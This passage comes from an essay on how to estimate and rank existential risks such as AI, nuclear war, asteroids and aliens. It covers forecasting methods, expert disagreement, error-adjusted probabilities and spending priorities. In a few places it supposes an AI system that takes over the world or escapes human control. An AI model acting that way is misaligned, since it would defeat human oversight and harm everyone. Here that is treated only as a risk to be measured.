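Beard and colleagues rated each method on rigour (how well it uses the evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles doubt and bias), accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it) and utility (how much it helps with policy and communication).

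| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments such as the doomsday argument | very low | very low | high | very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | low | low | high | low |
| Fault trees | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Bayesian networks | high to medium | high | low | medium |
| Adapted large models | high | high | very low | high |
| One person's opinion | low to medium | very low | high | low |
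| Opinion surveys | medium | low | medium | low |
| Opinions weighted by past accuracy or reputation | low to medium | low | low | low |
| Structured discussion among experts | high to medium | medium | low | medium |
| Prediction markets | medium | low | medium | low |

The methods with the best ratings are all hard to use. A bigger problem for rankings is that the method usually depends on the threat. Astronomers can adapt detailed models for asteroids, while every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on opinion. Ord's table mixes estimates based on models with estimates based on opinion. The 2022 forecasting tournament, which came after the review, was closer to a structured discussion.

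A clear method doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate either. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza would cause a pandemic, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Answers also depend on how an interviewer asks the question. When David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. After he challenged them to explain why and had them think through what such a disease would be like, only one still called it impossible.

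### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before taking the number seriously. That evidence could be past cases, a theory or the forecaster's record of good judgement.

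Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction from AI has no similar past cases, though researchers have looked for comparisons. Freitas Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) collects some and lists risks over ten years, risks over fifty years and risks per event separately, which at least avoids mixing units. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can predict from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents whether engineers will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

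Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from large asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extend the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to larger impacts that nobody has seen. They also use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and how people govern them, and researchers have no comparable theory for predicting either.

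The rankings therefore rest on judgement, and experts disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a record of accurate forecasts can't show who is right, because ordinary questions hardly test how well people estimate the probability of very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except for answering 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two answer different questions, showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

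Fewer questions are needed if both forecasters answer the same ones. By my calculation, about 100,000 would be enough under the more sensitive rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. So a test is possible in principle, but no forecaster has a record like that, and skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

Another possible test is to compare forecasts of smaller losses with what happens. Such losses may occur often enough to check, and the results might show something about larger ones. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast harm from AI, ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of the largest disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

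Testing forecasters on smaller events works well when large events are bigger versions of small ones. Beard and colleagues describe Gordon Woo's similar proposal to count near misses. If asteroids of a certain size hit Earth once every 250 years on average, a given century has a 67% chance of no hit, but astronomers can still learn from the asteroids that pass nearby. An AI system that takes over the world, however, may not be a bigger version of one that loses a company money, so someone who forecasts small AI accidents well could still be wrong about extinction.

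Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published figures for AI are too high, partly because of who chooses to study the subject. They leave aside reasons the figures might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom should bear the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it doesn't show whether the figures are too high or too low. When they reposted the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they wrote that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI.

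The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a similar criticism. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her as saying that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". Part of the spread comes from different questions. The article compares one group's estimate of a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill most of humanity by 2200 with the tournament superforecasters' estimate of a 2.1% chance that one will kill at least a tenth by 2100. Véliz also thinks that superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, a judgement that, even if weak, requires some knowledge of the risk.

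### Whose idea of a catastrophe?

Rankings depend on which outcomes count as existential catastrophes, and better evidence would not settle that. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the most influential definitions of existential risk reflect an unusual combination of values: total utilitarianism (aiming for the largest possible sum of wellbeing), transhumanism (seeing value in going beyond human biology) and strong longtermism (giving priority to the distant future). In Bostrom's later work, failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without much new technology would count as one, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

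That definition can reverse a ranking. Under it, a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI could itself be an existential catastrophe, while someone who cares only about extinction might see the ban as protection.

Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but object that a small, unrepresentative group with wealthy supporters has too much influence over decisions that affect everyone. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from judgments about how bad each outcome would be. A ranking can do this by giving separate probabilities for extinction, collapse without recovery and permanent tyranny, and leaving readers to judge how bad each would be.

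### Are a war estimate and an alien estimate the same kind of number?

Beard and colleagues distinguish frequentist probabilities, which describe how often something happens, from Bayesian ones, which describe how strongly a person believes something and should change with new evidence. The distinction matters to whether the probabilities of war and alien attack can be meaningfully compared, because historians have wars to count but no alien attacks.

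The comparison is still possible, as an example with two coins shows. The first coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, while the second has never been tossed and could have any bias. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, so someone who has to bet now has no reason to prefer either. But new evidence would change the second estimate more easily. If each coin then landed heads ten times in a row, the estimate for the first would rise only to 50.5%, while the estimate for the second would rise to 92%.

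An estimate of the risk of nuclear war can draw on decades of peace and a list of close calls, but an estimate of the alien threat has so little evidence behind it that discovering one hostile civilisation nearby could raise it a millionfold. A good ranking should therefore give each probability a separate confidence rating, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does with its findings. In an earlier working paper, Rowe and Beard also recommended confidence measures, along with ranking the quality of probabilistic information.

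The numbers can also rest on different assumptions about human responses, as one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids would hit Earth if nobody tried to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because people build the systems and also work on controlling them. Ord's figures allow for people responding to the dangers, so comparing his AI estimate with an impact rate that leaves out deflection would make AI look relatively safer than it is.

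### Do decisions imply probabilities anyway?

Supporters of forecasting reply that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safety measure costs $80 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that kills 8 billion people. If a government thinks it worth spending $1 million to save a life, the measure is worth buying when

p × 1/10 × 8 billion × $1 million > $80 billion

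which means when the risk p is above 1 in 10,000. A government that refuses is acting as though the risk were lower than that, or as though the measure would not work.

The reply is correct, but a decision shows only which side of a threshold someone's probability is on, and that threshold depends on the measure's cost and effect. In this example, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the tournament experts' 3% both justify buying the measure, so the two groups don't need to settle their disagreement. If the measure cost $8 trillion, the threshold would be 1% and they would disagree about what to do. The government's choice would then depend on the disputed number, and having to choose wouldn't make any estimate more accurate.

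This reply doesn't answer another of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections, which is that a private investor can act on a hunch but a government that restricts people should be able to explain why. In their example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would place real burdens on companies and users because of a speculative danger, and a policymaker who can only point to someone's guess has not justified it.

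Narayanan and Kapoor's advice also depends on a judgement about risk. They want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. A reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Rejecting restrictions makes sense if the risk is low, or if restrictions would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions would probably make things worse, but that forecast is uncertain too.

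### How people form their own estimates

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that Jacob Tsimerman, who had given up mathematical research to work on AI safety, asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers agreed, partly because he didn't know how seriously to take the danger. Until recently he had worried more about climate change, and had avoided the subject of AI risk because he feared it would force him to face moral responsibilities.

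He describes the debate as layers. The bottom layer contains the arguments that occur to people at once, the next contains the usual replies, and the one above contains the replies to those. His own reasons for doubting the danger had mostly come from the bottom layer. In early 2025, for example, his main argument began from the premise that an AI system would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks people who dismiss the risk for such reasons should at least know the usual replies, but he is far too uncertain to argue for any position.

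This suggests that a person's estimate can depend on where they stopped reading. It also helps explain why intelligent people who have spent little time on a subject can be confident in estimates that are too high or too low. Reading further doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the people who continue are often those who found the first few arguments worrying.

Feelings about unfamiliar dangers could distort a ranking too. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, Broad and Metz (2026) quote James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, as saying that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. For example, they see flying as more dangerous than driving, although it isn't. He expects AI to cause great concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it.

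People could rank AI too high and nuclear war too low because AI is new and nuclear weapons are familiar. But familiarity doesn't seem to have made Americans complacent about nuclear weapons, since far more of them chose nuclear war than AI as a likely cause of human extinction in the 2025 YouGov poll. Hammitt canyse accident statistics for planes and cars to show that people worry too much about flying. There are no similar statistics for extinction, so we can't tell whether people exaggerate a danger just because it is new and frightening.

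### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low estimates have a problem of their own. A calculation may give a risk of one in a billion, but the chance of a mistake in the calculation is usually much higher than that. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg express the problem with this formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it isn't. Suppose a sound argument would give a risk of one in a billion, you are 99.9% sure that it is sound, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it fails. Then

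P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. That is 1,000 times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. To bring the second term down to one in a billion, you would have to be 99.9999% sure of the argument.

The effect on high estimates is much smaller. Someone who is 90% confident in an argument that puts AI risk at 10%, and would estimate 1% if the argument were wrong, gets 9.1%. Allowing for mistakes therefore tends to raise the lowest estimates in a ranking and narrow the gaps.

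Asteroids stay low in the ranking because a second line of evidence limits their estimated risk. Humanity's long survival suggests that the total risk from natural causes is below about 0.1% per century, even if the astronomers' calculations are wrong. If we are 99.9% confident in those calculations, the chance of a mistake adds at most about one in a million to the risk. That would roughly double Ord's estimate, which is also about one in a million.

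The low estimates for nuclear war and aliens are less secure. The calculation that gave nuclear extinction a yearly risk of 1 in 170 billion relied on rough assumptions about how famine leads to extinction. If someone has 90% confidence in that calculation and otherwise assumes a risk of 1 in 18 million (the result of using Luke Oman's higher figure), the combined risk is about 1 in 180 million, nearly 1,000 times higher. For aliens, the distances between stars limit a reactive attack but not an attack by a probe that is already here. If someone has 99% confidence in the distance argument and assumes a 1 in 10,000 risk of attack if it fails, the total is about one in a million, roughly equal to the risk from asteroids. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and no survival record limits what it could be.

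Narayanan and Kapoor say that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. The most important term in the formula is therefore often a guess. This seriously limits the formula's use for producing an accurate figure, but it still shows when a very small estimate is more precise than its author can justify.

### When does an order survive the uncertainty?

A ranking can be useful even if every number in it is rough, as long as the gaps are large enough. Suppose the median estimates for two threats are 1% and 0.1%, and each is uncertain by a factor of ten. More precisely, the logarithm of each risk follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is a factor of ten, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the true risk lies between a tenth of the median and ten times it. If the errors are independent, the probability that the first threat really is greater is

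Φ(log₁₀(ratio of medians) ÷ √(s₁² + s₂²))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations in powers of ten, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. The ratio is 10 and both standard deviations are 1, so the result is Φ(1/√2), or about 76%. The order would therefore be wrong about one time in four.

| Ratio of the two medians | Both uncertain by a factor of 3 | By a factor of 10 | By a factor of 100 |
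|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 69% | 60% |
| 10 | 93% | 76% | 64% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 92% | 76% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 98% | 86% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96% |

Ord estimates that the risk from AI is 100,000 times the risk from asteroids, so even very large errors would not reverse their order. He estimates that it is 100 times the risk from nuclear war. Ord gave his own margin of error as a factor of three, but the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed from each other by a factor of eight, and a factor of ten may be more realistic. With errors that large, Ord's ranking of AI above nuclear war would be right 92% of the time. The superforecasters put AI only five times higher than nuclear war, so their ranking would be right 69% of the time.

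These figures assume that the errors in the two estimates are independent, but people who think AI could easily kill everyone tend to think the same of nuclear war, because they see humanity as fragile. If humanity is less fragile than they think, both estimates are too high, but the order may still be right. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the chance that the order is right rises from 76% to 84%. Longer rankings are less reliable. If a third threat has a median of 0.01% and the same uncertainty, the chance that all three are in the right order is about 54%, assuming independent errors.

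Aliens are harder to rank because the risk they pose is much more uncertain. The earlier illustration used a probability of 1 in 25 million for a reactive attack this century, which is 25,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for nuclear war. If the alien figure is uncertain by a factor of 10,000 and the nuclear one by a factor of ten, there is an 86% chance that nuclear war is the greater danger. The 25,000-fold gap is then about as reliable as a fivefold gap between two threats that researchers understand fairly well.

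The threat that is probably greater may have the lower average risk. Suppose there is a 99% chance that aliens pose no danger and a 1% chance that the risk is 20%. The average is 0.2%, twice Ord's figure for nuclear war, even though nuclear war would almost certainly be more dangerous. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but preferred to show the whole range, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Anyone who wants to minimise expected deaths must still use the average, but the range shows how much it depends on a few unlikely possibilities.

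### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Unlikely possibilities have an extreme effect when the possible harm is vast. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's calculation that settling the universe could make 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives possible. If that many lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10⁴⁰ is worth 10¹⁸ lives, over 100 million times the number of people alive today. Almost any story about aliens could then justify more spending than feeding everyone on Earth would.

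Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the possible reward is infinite. They are right to be suspicious, because no evidence can distinguish a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰ from one of 1 in 10⁵⁰, so the conclusion depends entirely on a made-up number. There is usually an equally unsupported argument for the opposite conclusion. For example, a powerful radio beacon might attract attackers, but might also attract aliens who would save humanity from some other disaster.

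One possible answer is to ignore any probability below a cutoff, but many small risks can add up to a large one. A government with a cutoff of one in 100,000 would ignore each of a million independent one-in-a-million risks, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is 63%. A better rule would consider the total risk before ignoring any part of it, and require some evidence that a danger is more likely than its opposite. Thorstad's objection also helps, since a vast future is worth much less if later risks will probably cut it short.

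The large number of people who could live in the future matters when comparing extinction with a war that most people survive. It doesn't affect how two threats rank if both would cause extinction, because the same future is at stake in each.

Most of the AI debate doesn't depend on such numbers. Gowers reports the argument that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% (meaning 0.1 percentage points) would save over eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure would be about 800,000, which is still worth a great deal of effort. The doubtful assumption is that they could achieve the reduction, because a large risk doesn't imply that any particular project can reduce it.

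### From a ranking to a priority

The largest risk is not always the best place for the next dollar or the next researcher. What matters is how much risk that extra effort removes:

benefit = harm × risk × share of the risk removed

If two threats would do the same harm, the ratio of their risks shows how much larger a share of the smaller risk has to be removed to do the same good. On Ord's figures, a million dollars spent on nuclear war does as much good as a million spent on AI if it removes 100 times as large a share of the risk. On the superforecasters' figures, the share has to be five times as large.

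The table uses Ord's probabilities and invented figures for what an extra billion dollars could achieve.

| Threat | Risk this century | Share removed by an extra $1 billion | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

With these invented shares, the extra billion is best spent on reducing the risk of nuclear war, although AI is by far the larger risk. If the money could remove more than 1/5,000 of the AI risk, AI would come first. The order of the risks doesn't show where to spend the money. An alien attack might have no useful row in the table, because nobody knows of a measure that would reliably prevent one.

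The share of a risk that extra money removes depends on how much effort can reduce the risk and how neglected it is. The first people to work on a problem can usually do the easiest and most useful things, so extra money achieves less when a lot has already been spent. Astronomers have already tracked most of the large asteroids, which shows that effort can reduce the risk but also leaves less for extra money to achieve. Harford worries that the attention on AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. If funding follows attention, the next dollar could do more good if spent on those dangers, even if AI remains the greatest risk.

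Sometimes the best way to reduce a risk is to work on a later step in the causal chain. Benthall points out that if an engineered virus could kill everyone, AI might only hasten its invention, and people would need better public health institutions anyway. He finds it odd that warnings about AI cause so little concern about underinvestment in epidemiology or nuclear disarmament. Earlier invention would still be worse because it would leave less time to prepare, and cheap AI might enable many more people to make such a virus. But faster vaccines and better disease monitoring would help regardless of whether a person or an AI designed the virus, so a government could begin that work without first deciding whether AI or human conflict is the greater threat.
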